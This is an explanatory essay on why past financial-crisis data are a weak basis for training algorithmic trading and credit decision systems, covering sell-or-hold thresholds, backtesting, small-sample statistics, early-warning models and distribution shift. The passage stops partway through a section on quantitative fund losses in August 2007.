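# Limits of historical crisis data for training algorithmic decision-makers

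## Trading and decision algorithms, and the crisis data they learn from

An algorithmic decision-maker is software that chooses or carries out consequential actions, such as trades, loans or hospital alerts, with little or no human review of each one. Firms build most of this software from past records. For example, a lender fits a credit model to old loans and their repayment, and a fund fits a trading model to old prices and orders. This method works while new cases resemble those in the records, but they may not in a financial crisis. It is therefore unclear how well an algorithm's good results on past data, even data from past crises, predict what it would do in the next one.

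### Four kinds of decision-maker

Suppose a pension fund puts a program in charge of £100 million of shares, and one morning the market falls 6% in an hour. The program must decide whether to sell or hold. *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics (Danielsson, 2026), treats this as the choice institutions face at the onset of every crisis, whether to run or stay. Selling is right if a crisis follows, but if the market soon recovers, the fund will have sold near the bottom when it should have held.

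Whether the program should sell depends on the probability *p* that the fall turns into a crisis, the further loss *L* that selling would avoid, and the cost *C* of selling when no crisis follows (trading costs plus the missed rebound). Selling is better on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *C* is £2 million and *L* is £30 million, the program should sell once *p* passes 2/32, or about 6%. Ordinary market dips provide plenty of evidence about *C*, but evidence about *L*, and about which dips turn into crises, has to come from past crises.

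The simplest program follows a fixed rule, such as "sell half if the price falls 5% within an hour". A person writes the rule, but past data still influence it, because that person has usually checked how thresholds of 3%, 5% and 8% would have performed.

Supervised prediction relies more on the data. Developers assemble thousands of past cases, each with inputs (the size of the fall, trading volume, recent volatility) and a label learned later, such as whether prices fell another 10% within a month. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. For the pension fund, the model estimates *p*, and a separate rule turns that estimate into a trade. Credit models work the same way, with an applicant's details as inputs and default or repayment as the label.

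Reinforcement learning doesn't use labels. The program tries actions, receives a reward after each (say, profit minus a penalty for risk), and adjusts its policy, the mapping from situations to actions, to increase its expected total reward. This trial and error requires a market to trade in, so developers who have only recorded data must fill in what would have happened after a sale that nobody made. They usually take the shortcut of assuming that the sale would not have changed prices.

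An LLM agent is a large language model, a system trained to predict text, that developers have connected to tools so that it can act, which here means buying, selling or withdrawing money. Its training data is mostly text and may include histories of the 1929 crash, central bankers' memoirs and decades of market commentary, which together contain far more information about crises than any table of prices. But nearly all of the commentary on past crises comes from people who already knew how those crises ended.

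Real systems combine these kinds of algorithm. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, gives the example of a currency dealer that uses a language model to turn news into a sentiment signal. Prediction models then forecast prices, reinforcement learning tunes the timing and pricing of trades, and the system checks every order against fixed limits before sending it.

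### Training, validation and replay

Developers normally divide their data by date. The pension fund's team might train on 2005 to 2016, use 2017 to 2019 for validation (choosing among versions of the model), and hold back 2020 to 2022 for a final test. They keep the periods in order because a model fitted to 2020 and tested on 2008 would carry information that nobody had in 2008. The training years contain one global banking crisis and the test years contain the panic of March 2020, but the validation years contain no comparable event. The team therefore chooses a version using years when being quick to sell mostly cost money.

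Because crises are rare, a model can score well on accuracy without ever detecting one. Danielsson describes financial institutions as maximising profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and caring about survival on the remaining day. On a record like that, which covers about four years of trading, a model that predicts "no crisis" every day is right 99.9% of the time. Developers can, and often should, give the crisis day more weight in training, but the model still has only one crisis to learn from.

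Backtesting means running the full decision procedure over past data and calculating the profit or loss it would have made. It is usually a form of historical replay, in which the test data are recordings that do not react to what the algorithm does. In a replay, the pension fund's program sells its £100 million at 10:05 at the recorded price, and at 10:06 the market carries on as if the sale had never happened. This does no harm for a small order on a calm day. In a falling market with few buyers, a sale of £100 million would push the price down, and other holders would see the move and respond. Careful developers subtract an estimate of this price impact, which changes what the program receives for its shares but leaves everyone else's later behaviour as recorded.

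LLM agents raise a further problem in replay. A model asked what to do in early September 2008 may well have been trained on accounts of Lehman Brothers' failure later that month. Testing only on dates after the model's training text ends avoids this problem, but the test period is then short and may not include a crisis.

Adequate validation depends on the task. FMSB asks, at a minimum, that a model give the same output under the same conditions, and points out that firms can check a forecast's accuracy after the event even when they cannot explain it. That is sensible for a price forecast that a firm makes thousands of times a day, but a crisis forecast can be checked this way only after the loss has occurred. FMSB's other safeguard is a set of controls outside the model, such as price bounds, maximum order sizes and position limits, which cap the damage to a single firm whatever the model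 proposes. These controls do not settle whether selling is the right decision, or stop a hundred firms from each selling within their limits on the same morning.

### What the crisis record contains

In a financial crisis, many institutions cannot meet their obligations at the same time, or others fear they cannot, so lenders cut funding, owners sell assets for whatever they can get, and credit to households and businesses shrinks. Share prices can fall steeply without a crisis. Danielsson argues that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock. An operational failure that banks would absorb on a calm day could have deepened the crisis on 1 October 2008 or 16 March 2020. Two falls of 6% can therefore look alike in the price data used to fit a model but lead to opposite outcomes, because the outcome depends on how much participants had borrowed and from whom.

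The crisis record is the surviving data on past crises: prices, traded volumes, defaults, withdrawals, policy actions and, for recent decades, individual orders. Even the most detailed recent files have gaps in inconvenient places.

Market data don't include orders that nobody placed. They don't show that an investor would have bought at 10% below the lowest price, and they have a gap where a dealer stopped quoting. Yet the pension fund would want to know how much demand there is below the current price before selling. Lenders have a similar problem, since their files show how borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants they turned away would have repaid.

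Trading records also omit the reasons for a sale. If one fund sells because its lender has demanded more collateral and another because its manager is pessimistic, the two sales look identical. But if the price drops further, the indebted fund will have to sell again, while the pessimistic manager may start buying. Data on who owed what to whom would distinguish the two, but most of it is confidential. Supervisors see some of it, and Danielsson counts such data as one advantage the authorities have over private firms.

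Finally, where a central bank intervened in a crisis, the data show prices after the intervention but not what they would have been without it. Danielsson argues more broadly that in extreme conditions nobody knows the reaction functions of the public and private sectors, meaning the rules by which authorities and firms respond to events. Much of what happens in a crisis is endogenous, caused by participants' own reactions rather than by the outside shock, and the data record the results of those reactions far better than the rules behind them.

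### From trading floors to automated markets

The decision-makers in the record also keep changing. In 1929 customers telephoned or wired their orders to brokers, who traded face to face on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange while a mechanical ticker printed prices. Danielsson writes that the transatlantic cable of 1866 had already cut the news lag between London and New York from about ten days to nothing, but people still made the decisions. In the crash of October 1987, some of the selling came from computer programs and from portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall. In August 2007, funds running the same quantitative strategies unwound them at the same time. Today electronic systems match most orders on the large exchanges, and FMSB reports that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions.

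### How far AI makes trading decisions now

Automated trading and autonomous AI are easy to confuse. A program that splits a large order into small pieces over the day, on a schedule that a person wrote, is algorithmic trading and needs no AI. An autonomous AI agent might be an LLM that reads the news, forms a view and places the trade. Automated programs are widespread, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that very few autonomous agents operate in live markets.

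FMSB found AI mostly in small modules that feed larger conventional systems, such as a forecast of trading volume used by an ordinary execution program. Its practitioners knew of no generative AI trading directly and no fully autonomous system. FMSB speaks for the industry, and its members have reasons to describe their systems as well controlled, but regulators' surveys show a similar picture. In the third quarter of 2025, the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, collected 836 uses of AI from 728 firms. Its *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists ten in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, and classes 5% of all uses as having the human out of the loop. The sample leans towards small firms, with 184 respondents from Portugal and 135 from Malta but only eight from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest electronic trading firms have their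 headquarters. It may therefore miss much of the most important trading.

The best recent figures for Britain come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. About 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades or planned to within the coming year. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe only the participating firms, not the whole sector. The percentages are also shares of firms rather than of money, so one very large user could matter more than the 2%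 suggests.

Reports from trading desks are consistent with this. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), cites the Financial Times' finding that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Citadel and Bridgewater are extending its use in research and operations, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders say that the risk of rogue agents will keep people in the job for a while. There is some reason to doubt these accounts, because Barnes (2026) suspects that firms are building more than they say in public, though he reports limited live use in core trading in *FILS US 2026*, a preview of an industry conference.

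Financial firms are making more use of AI, but how fast is less clear. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. (She cites FMSB on current use, so the two are not independent sources.) Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that 30% already used agents and another 25% were piloting them, with uses including some trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. Outside trading, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of industry respondents had reached at least the pilot stage with AI for credit risk modelling, and 58% for fraud detection.

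Danielsson goes further and says that bank treasuries, which manage cash and funding, are already among the largest users of AI in banks, so an AI would decide whether to protect the institution in a shock. The British figures do not yet support the claim that an AI would make that decision. But thin crisis data is a problem even without full autonomy. If a model has learned from calm years how much trading volume to expect, and a conventional program uses that forecast to decide how much to sell, its sales in a panic will be based on what the model learned in calm years.

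### The central argument

Danielsson uses the term "wrong-way risk" for the danger that people trust AI more as it performs well in normal times, even though it is least reliable when the stakes are highest. The steps below set out the case against relying on the crisis record.

1. Crises are few. The record holds too few of them to pin down the tail, the rare and extreme end of the distribution of outcomes, where the decision to sell or hold matters most.
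2. Present participants differ from those in the record. Their technology, debts and rules have changed, which produces distribution shift, a difference between the process that generated the training data and the process the algorithm meets in use.
3. The algorithm changes the crisis. FMSB imagines a learning agent that takes a price fall for a signal, unaware that its own selling caused the fall, and sells faster. Many agents may also act alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined that possibility in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

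Conclusion: good performance on the crisis record does not show that an algorithm will perform well in the next crisis.

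## How few crises there are, and what can be learned from them

Economists disagree on how many financial crises there have been, but by any count a single country has had few. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. Most countries have had at least one, but only five have had more than two: Argentina with four, and Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nicaragua and Ukraine with three each. A developer who trains an algorithm only on one country's banking crises will therefore nearly always have at most two examples from the past half-century.

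### What counts as a crisis

An episode counts as a crisis if there is significant distress in the banking system (runs, losses or closures) and a significant policy response. Laeven and Valencia call a response significant if the authorities use at least three of six measures, which include nationalising banks, guaranteeing their debts and lending them more than 5% of deposits and foreign liabilities. An episode can also count without a significant policy response if losses are very heavy, for example when bad loans exceed 20% of all loans.

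The two economists acknowledge that these thresholds are a matter of judgement. When Credit Suisse failed in 2023, central bank support reached 4.5% of the Swiss banking system's liabilities, just below the 5% threshold. After Silicon Valley Bank and two other American banks failed the same year, support peaked at about 1%. Neither episode counts as a systemic crisis, largely because the authorities stopped the trouble from spreading. Excluding such episodes is reasonable for a list of crises, but it leaves a gap in training data. A program deciding whether to sell needs examples of both falls that become crises and falls that someone contains, because it has to distinguish between them.

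The labels can also arrive years late. Eight of the 13 episodes added in the 2026 edition began between 2014 and 2016, years the previous edition already covered. Most of the 13 followed shocks outside finance, such as the oil price collapse that hit Angola and Chad, and a program trading London shares would learn very little from them. It would learn more from the market panic of March 2020, which isn't on the list because the banks withstood it.

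Longer histories exist for richer countries. NBER's *Jordà-Schularick-Taylor Macrohistory* describes a database with yearly figures for 17 advanced economies since 1870. Macro Hive, a financial research firm, reports 90 crises in it up to 2016, compared with 102 in Reinhart and Rogoff's list for 1870 to 2010 and 69 in Bordo and colleagues' list for 1880 to 1997. The totals differ partly because the lists cover different years and partly because researchers disagree about what to include. *Historical Banking Crises* (Baron and Dieckelmann, 2019) sets out the limitations of the existing lists and reviews newer quantitative ways of dating crises. One approach looks for large falls in bank share prices, which picks up episodes of distress that never became panics.

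### Two crises in fifty years

If a country had two crises in 50 years, the obvious estimate of its crisis rate is 4% a year, but that estimate is very uncertain. If crises arrive independently at a constant rate, the number in 50 years follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing two or more crises would be only about 2.5% if the true rate were 0.5% a year, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 2.5% if it were 14%. These rates are the ends of an exact 95% interval, so the record is compatible with anything from one crisis in two centuries to one every seven years.

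That range is wide enough to change the pension fund's decision. With the costs used earlier, its program should sell once the probability of a crisis passes about 6%. If falls as sharp as the one it faces come once a year, and every crisis starts with one, the probability that a given fall turns into a crisis equals the yearly crisis rate. At the best estimate, 4%, the program should hold, but over much of the range it should sell.

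Pooling countries narrows the range. The long database covers 17 economies from 1870 to 2016 and records 90 crises in 2,499 country-years, a rate of 3.6%, with a 95% interval of about 2.9% to 4.4%. This calculation treats the crises as independent, but Laeven and Valencia find that they come in waves: Latin America in the early 1980s, the former Soviet bloc, Asia, then the global crisis of 2008. If the 90 crises carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 2.2% to 5.6%.

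Pooling also assumes that all the countries and periods share one crisis rate. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, use an earlier edition of Laeven and Valencia's data to estimate that the typical OECD country is in crisis one year in 43, or 2.3% of the time. That rate is below the entire narrower interval, so the choice of countries, dates and definition can affect the estimate more than sampling error does.

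### Why minute-by-minute data do not help

Prices within a crisis are not independent, so a trading firm cannot count each one as a separate observation. Two month-long panics supply more than 16,000 one-minute prices, since a month contains about 21 trading days and a New York trading day has 390 minutes. But if the central bank steps in during one crisis and stays out of the other, its decision in each crisis affects every later price in that crisis.

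Statisticians measure the problem with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. For *n* observations in equal clusters of *m*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Suppose the developer wants to know the average cost of waiting an hour before selling in a crisis, and half of the variation in that cost comes from differences between one crisis and another, so that *ρ* is 0.5. The 16,000 observations are then worth about four. Recording prices every second multiplies the data by 60 and leaves the effective sample at four, because however large *m* becomes, each crisis contributes at most 1/*ρ*.

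Finer data help with questions whose answers vary mostly within a crisis, such as how quickly dealers restore their quotes after a large sale. For those questions, *ρ* is small, and thousands of observations may provide as much information as hundreds of independent ones. Finer data help least in predicting whether a fall will end in a crisis, because each episode gives only one answer.

### Extreme value theory

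Another way round the shortage is to learn from days that were bad but not disastrous. This is the idea behind extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tail. An analyst picks a threshold *u*, such as a daily loss of 2%, and studies only the exceedances, the amounts by which losses pass it. In the 1970s Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that, for a wide class of distributions, exceedances over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that a loss *X* passes the threshold by more than *y*, given that it passes it at all, is then

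P(*X* − *u* > *y* | *X* > *u*) = (1 + *ξy*/*β*)^(−1/*ξ*).

Here *β* sets the scale of the exceedances and *ξ* determines the shape of the tail. When *ξ* is positive, 1/*ξ* is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 3, for example, doubling the size of a very large loss makes it about eight times rarer.

Suppose losses pass 2% on five days a year and *β* is 1%. A century then contains about 500 exceedances, and the loss that the market should pass once in that time is *u* + (*β*/*ξ*)(500^*ξ* − 1). Only the tail index changes in this table:

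| Tail index | Once-in-a-century daily loss |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 2 | 45% |

The analyst has to estimate the index from the same limited record. Twenty years of data would contain 100 exceedances. If the true index is 3 (*ξ* = 0.33), the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.13, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.59. With *β* held at 1%, the once-in-a-century loss could then be anywhere from 10% to 68%. Estimating *β* as well narrows this range somewhat, because the two errors partly offset each other, but the clustering of bad days widens it again. A higher threshold makes the Pareto approximation more accurate but leaves fewer days for fitting it.

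All of this assumes that future extreme losses follow the same distribution as past ones, and that moderately bad days follow the same distribution as catastrophic ones. The assumption fails if, for instance, banks pursue profit on ordinary bad days but focus on survival in a crisis. Generators of synthetic scenarios that use the Pareto distribution have the same problem. Extreme value theory is still better than fitting a bell curve to every day's returns, which would make a 20% daily fall practically impossible. It helps the pension fund estimate *L*, the size of the loss to fear, but offers little help in estimating *p*, the probability that this morning's fall is the start of such a loss.

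### Early warnings from a few crises

The quiet years before a crisis may contain evidence about *p*. In their survey of the research, Sufi and Taylor conclude that crises do not occur randomly and that booms precede them. If so, a model can detect a recurring rise in credit and house prices, for which there are many more quarters of data than for panics.

Fouliard, Howell and Rey (2021), in *Answering the Queen*, tested this with data on seven countries from 1985 to 2019. They aimed to recognise the three years before a systemic crisis, which would give regulators time to make banks build up capital. They assembled 26 forecasting models, which they call experts, ranging from central banks' existing warning models to random forests (averages of many decision trees). Some models were trained on one country's data and others on the pooled data. An algorithm then combined their forecasts, giving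 each expert a weight that shrank exponentially with its past errors. It updated the weights with a three-year delay, because nobody knows a quarter was "pre-crisis" until the crisis arrives.

The test needed one crisis to learn from and a later one to predict, which ruled out Spain and the United States. The main results cover the four countries below. The score is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter as riskier than a randomly chosen other quarter, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

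| Country | Crisis learned from | Crisis predicted | Score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1991–95 | 2008–09 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| United Kingdom | 1991–94 | 2007–10 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Germany | 2001–03 | 2007–13 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Italy | 1991–97 | 2011–13 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The warning for France rose sharply at the start of 2005, three years before the crisis, mostly because of credit and housing variables. That is impressive for a system trained on one French crisis, but the four predicted crises were all part of the global crisis and its European aftermath, so they are much closer to one test than to four. The economists also chose their variables after 2008, though they point out that any reader of Irving Fisher's 1933 work on debt would have chosen most of the same ones.

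These scores also rely on figures that statistical agencies may have revised later. Using only the data available at the time, which meant leaving out the credit and housing series, lowered the French score to 0.84 and produced false alarms in 2014 and 2018. Fouliard and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the missing series. A regulator in 2005 would have had some credit and housing data, so its score might have fallen between the two.

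The later version of *Answering the Queen*, which added Vania Stavrakeva as an author, gives a mathematical guarantee that the combined forecast will eventually do about as well as the best mixture of models chosen with hindsight. For *N* models and *T* periods, the tightest form of the 2021 bound limits the total excess error to √(2*T* ln *N*). With 26 models and the 71 quarters of the French test, that allows an average excess of 0.30 a quarter on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster who never predicted a crisis would have had an average error of only about 0.18. The guarantee is therefore almost uninformative at this sample size, and the case for the method depends on how it performed.

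*Is this Time Different?* (Fouliard, Rey and Stavrakeva, 2022) partly addresses the complaint about a single wave by applying the method to the longer Jordà-Schularick-Taylor data. They needed at least two crises before 1929 to fit their models, and only six of the 17 countries had enough history: the United States, France, Italy, Japan, Spain and the Netherlands. They report that, starting with models fitted to data ending no later than 1922, they predicted the crisis of 1929 and every later systemic crisis in those countries three years ahead, with generally few false alarms in the calm decades after the Second World War. By contrast, a Bank of England staff paper that Macro Hive summarises left 1930 to 1945 out of its tests. Predicting crises nearly a century apart is good evidence that some pattern recurs in the years before them.

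Even a good warning system will raise many false alarms, because pre-crisis periods are uncommon. If crises start at a rate of 4% a year, about 12% of quarters fall in the three years before one. If a model catches 80% of those quarters and wrongly flags 10% of the others, nearly half of its alarms will be false. A regulator can tolerate that if it responds by asking banks for somewhat more capital, but a fund that sold all its shares at each alarm would miss years of gains.

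### Predicting who will sell

Clayton and Coppola (2025), in *Financial Regulation and AI*, ask the narrower question of which investors will sell which assets. They built a graph transformer, a neural network for data that form a web. Each investor and asset is a point in the web, and each holding is a link. The network first describes every point by its own features, such as a fund's size or a bond's currency. It then updates each description using those of the points linked to it, and learns how much weight to give each link. After three rounds of updates, the description of a fund reflects what it holds, who else holds those assets and what else those investors own.

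The network was trained on about 14 years of quarterly holdings, from 2005 to 2019. When some of the holdings were hidden, its reconstructions had a correlation above 0.90 with the true positions. Predicting the next quarter's trades was much harder. Its predictions had a correlation of just under 0.30 with the actual trades, which means they explained about 9% of the variation. That result held up in the crash of 2020, which came after the training data ended. *AI could spot the next financial crisis*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, says the model accurately predicted trading in that crash, which is generous for a correlation of this size. Still, a regulator watching thousands of funds could use a modest ability to rank them.

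The design partly avoids the problem of clustered data. For each asset and quarter, Clayton and Coppola subtract the average trade, so the network predicts which holders will sell more than others. One crisis contains many such comparisons. But the subtraction removes any movement that all holders share. If every fund sold 20% of its holding of the same bond, the target would show nothing unusual. The network therefore cannot learn from this task to predict the start or size of a general sell-off, the kind of event that appears only a few times in the record.

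A newer version covers nearly $40 trillion of assets held by nonbank investors. In *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation*, Clayton and Coppola (2026) report that it explains over ten times as much of the differences between assets' returns during stress as traditional approaches do. It also gave informative estimates for whole asset classes that they left out of its training, which suggests that it has learned something more general than the habits of particular funds.

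### Fragility and how to act

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that learning of this kind can prevent or manage the worst crises. They accept that crises share underlying causes: heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets, and mistrust between firms that cannot see each other's positions. But they think these causes are too abstract to guide a regulator, because every crisis differs in its details and the authorities usually learn only afterwards which data mattered. In 2008 the crucial data concerned subprime mortgages packaged into complex securities. Anyone searching for such a weakness in advance faces a nearly endless list of candidates, most of them false alarms.

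Danielsson and Uthemann go too far when they argue that severe crises are surprises almost by definition, because the authorities would have prevented any they saw coming. Authorities can see a danger and fail to act on it, and Danielsson and Uthemann themselves describe how lobbying and politics interfere with this kind of regulation. The early-warning results also suggest that the general build-up is visible years ahead, even if the details are not. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Fouliard and colleagues concede that their method cannot foresee a type of crisis that has never happened, such as one that begins with a cyberattack.

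The warning models detect fragility, a state in which a shock would do unusual damage. Detecting it can be enough to change a decision. Suppose 3% of sharp falls turn into crises when the warning is off, and 15% when it is on. With its threshold of 6%, the pension fund should hold in the first case and sell in the second. But the 15% would have to be estimated from the few sharp falls that happened while a warning was on.

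Knowing how to act is even harder for a central bank, because it also needs to know what its intervention would do. In Clayton and Coppola's theory, the best intervention depends on the product of its effect on prices and the benefit of raising them. A forecast of which bonds investment funds will sell off improves the estimate of the benefit. A central bank that already knows its purchases support bond prices can use the forecast to decide where to buy, but even a perfect forecast is of little use without some idea of what the purchases would do.

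Past crises are a poor source of that missing knowledge. Danielsson and Uthemann note that the goals of each rescue depend on the politics of the moment, so earlier rescues may offer little guidance. There are also few crises to learn from. Laeven and Valencia track six measures, each either used or not, which makes 64 possible combinations. If their 164 crises were spread evenly across these combinations, there would be fewer than three examples of each, even ignoring differences in the size, order and timing of the measures.

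## How markets and decision systems differ from those in past crises

Even a long list of past crises may be a poor guide to the next one, because markets have changed so much since most of them happened. In October 1987, many investors trying to sell could not reach their brokers by telephone. In May 2010, one program sold 35,000 S&P 500 futures contracts in 13 minutes. A model trained on the 1987 crash might learn something lasting about panic, but it would learn a pace of trading that no longer applies.

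### Distribution shift

Let *x* stand for a prediction model's inputs and *y* for the outcome it learns to predict, such as whether a crisis followed. The probability of any given pair is the product of two factors:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*).

Distribution shift means that P(*x*, *y*), how often a situation *x* and an outcome *y* occur together, differs between the training data and use. P(*x*, *y*) is the product of P(*x*), how often the situation arises, and P(*y* | *x*), how often the outcome follows from it, so at least one of these has changed. Statisticians call it covariate shift when only P(*x*) changes, and concept shift (or concept drift) when P(*y* | *x*) changes.

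These have very different consequences for the pension fund, which should sell once the probability of a crisis passes about 6%. The figures below are invented.

| | Sharp falls a year | Share that become crises | Right decision in a sharp fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training record | 1 | 3% | Hold |
| Covariate shift | 5 | 3% | Hold |
| Concept shift | 1 | 12% | Sell |

A program fitted to the training record would hold its positions through every sharp fall. Under covariate shift, sharp falls are more frequent, but holding is still correct. Under concept shift, holding is a costly mistake, even though the program's inputs would look normal.

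Covariate shift does harm when a model performs poorly in rare situations and those situations become common. Developers can correct for it by weighting each training case by P(*x*) in use divided by P(*x*) in training. If sharp falls make up 1% of the training hours but 5% of the hours in use, each of those training hours gets a weight of five. The method fails if today's fall is larger than any in the training data, because there are no comparable cases to reweight. It also doesn't correct for concept shift, because the outcomes in the old cases no longer follow from their inputs.

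Crises might also become more common without looking any different beforehand, which statisticians call label shift. Multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of the new crisis odds to the old ones corrects for this. Suppose 3% of sharp falls became crises in the training data, the true share is now 6%, and the model gives this morning's fall a 4% chance. The corrected figure is about 8%, so the fund should sell. But the correction requires knowing that the rate has doubled, and the last section showed that this rate is hard to estimate.

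Rarity is a different problem from concept shift because it can mislead a model even when nothing has changed. Bank Underground's *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability* (2020) gives an example using fatal terrorist attacks in the United States. In the 31 years to August 2001 there were 109 such attacks, and the 95th percentile was three deaths. Adding one more month, which included 11 September, raised the 95th percentile to 13. An estimate can jump like this simply because the tail holds few observations, in which case more data from the same process would steady it. If concept shift has made the estimate wrong, more data from before the shift will only increase the model's confidence in it.

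In practice, whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends on what the developer measured. Let *z* stand for something missing from the inputs, such as how much other funds have borrowed. Then

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) P(*z* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the possible values of *z*. Suppose a sharp fall becomes a crisis 2% of the time when funds have borrowed little and 20% of the time when they have borrowed heavily. If borrowing is heavy in a tenth of sharp falls, a model that sees only prices will learn a probability of 3.8%. If heavy borrowing then spreads to half of them, the true figure becomes 11%. To the price model this is concept shift. A model with data on borrowing would see only a change in its inputs, and could still give the right answer.

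### Profit on most days and survival on one

In *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem*, a column for the economics site VoxEU, Danielsson (2024) argues that P(*y* | *x*) changes abruptly when a crisis begins, because banks will then accept large losses to survive. They stop lending, hoard cash and move it into the safest assets, which today means reserves at the central bank. Danielsson's figure of one crisis day in 1,000 is a round number. If a crisis occurs every 43 years, it implies that the acute phase of each lasts about 16 days.

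A single objective can produce both kinds of behaviour. Danielsson cites a criterion that A. D. Roy proposed in 1952, under which a bank maximises expected profit subject to P(ruin) ≤ *α*, where *α* is a small probability. Suppose a bank has £20 billion of cash and its treasurer thinks it needs £8 billion to be safe. On ordinary days the safety limit has no effect, and the bank lends more whenever the interest rate on offer rises. If the treasurer then decides that £25 billion might be necessary, the bank calls in loans however high the rate goes, and may even treat a high rate as a sign that the borrower is in trouble.

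A model fitted to ordinary days would have learned that higher rates bring out more lending, and would have gotten the sign of that relationship wrong on the day the limit applied. A more flexible model would have done no better, because data from days when the limit had no effect contain no information about where it lies.

Standard risk measures have the same weakness. The best known is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Over 1,000 days, losses should exceed it about ten times, and by Danielsson's count at least nine of those days belong to the profit-seeking regime. He concludes that the measure is uninformative about crises. A senior decision-maker told him after 2008 that they had used the models up to a point and then stopped.

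One difficulty with training on crisis data is that it records what happened when people, often those who did not usually make such decisions, set their models aside and used their own judgement. A firm that leaves the decision to software will not reproduce that behaviour, and neither will its competitors if they do the same. When the investment firm Archegos failed to meet its lenders' demands for collateral in 2021, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs acted almost immediately and mostly avoided losses. Nomura and Credit Suisse held long meetings and lost about $2 billion and $5.5 billion respectively. Software would have decided without meetings, but if all four banks had sold at the same time, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs might have done much worse.

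The two-regime argument is strong against training only on calm data, but weaker against training on past crises, because data from those crises do show banks trying to survive. Danielsson therefore adds that each calm period also differs from the one before. After a crisis, people stop overlooking the risk that caused it, and new limits on hedging change how prices move. This is plausible, but Danielsson goes too far in claiming that behaviour in normal times cannot predict behaviour in a crisis. Clayton and Coppola's network, trained on holdings up to 2019, still had a modest ability to predict which funds would sell which assets in the 2020 crash. The evidence from market episodes in which machines took part is also more mixed.

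### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a set of rules for selling shares as prices drop to keep the fund above a chosen floor. In one simple version, a fund worth £100 million with a floor of £90 million keeps four times the difference, £40 million, in shares. If shares fall 10%, the fund is worth £96 million and the rule allows only £24 million in shares. The fund holds £36 million in shares, so it must sell a third of its holding while the market is falling.

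Most of these funds sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), a Boston Fed article, describes the cascade theory, which it calls perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. In this theory, share prices fell for ordinary economic reasons, and insurers' sales then pushed futures below the value of the shares. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the shares to profit from the difference, which lowered share prices and set off more sales by insurers.

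The theory explains how fast prices fell better than it explains how widely the fall spread. Share prices also fell steeply in countries with little portfolio insurance, and in Tokyo they dropped more than 13% overnight. Before New York opened on 20 October, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with liquidity (ready cash and credit). According to *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007), the crash had lowered prices and severely impaired the working of markets, and the Fed took several steps to support them.

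The funds could not have seen the danger in earlier data. Futures on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, had traded only since 1982, so there was no record of how they behaved in a crash. Portfolio insurance had become widely used even more recently. A fund could have tested its rule on data from 1929 or 1974 and found that it worked, because nobody else was following it in those years.

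### Quantitative funds in August 2007

The losses of August 2007 fell almost entirely on funds that used computer models to choose shares. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold an equal value of others short (borrowing them to sell, hoping to buy them back at a lower price). A rise or fall in the overall market should not affect such a fund's returns. These funds lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, while American shares rose.

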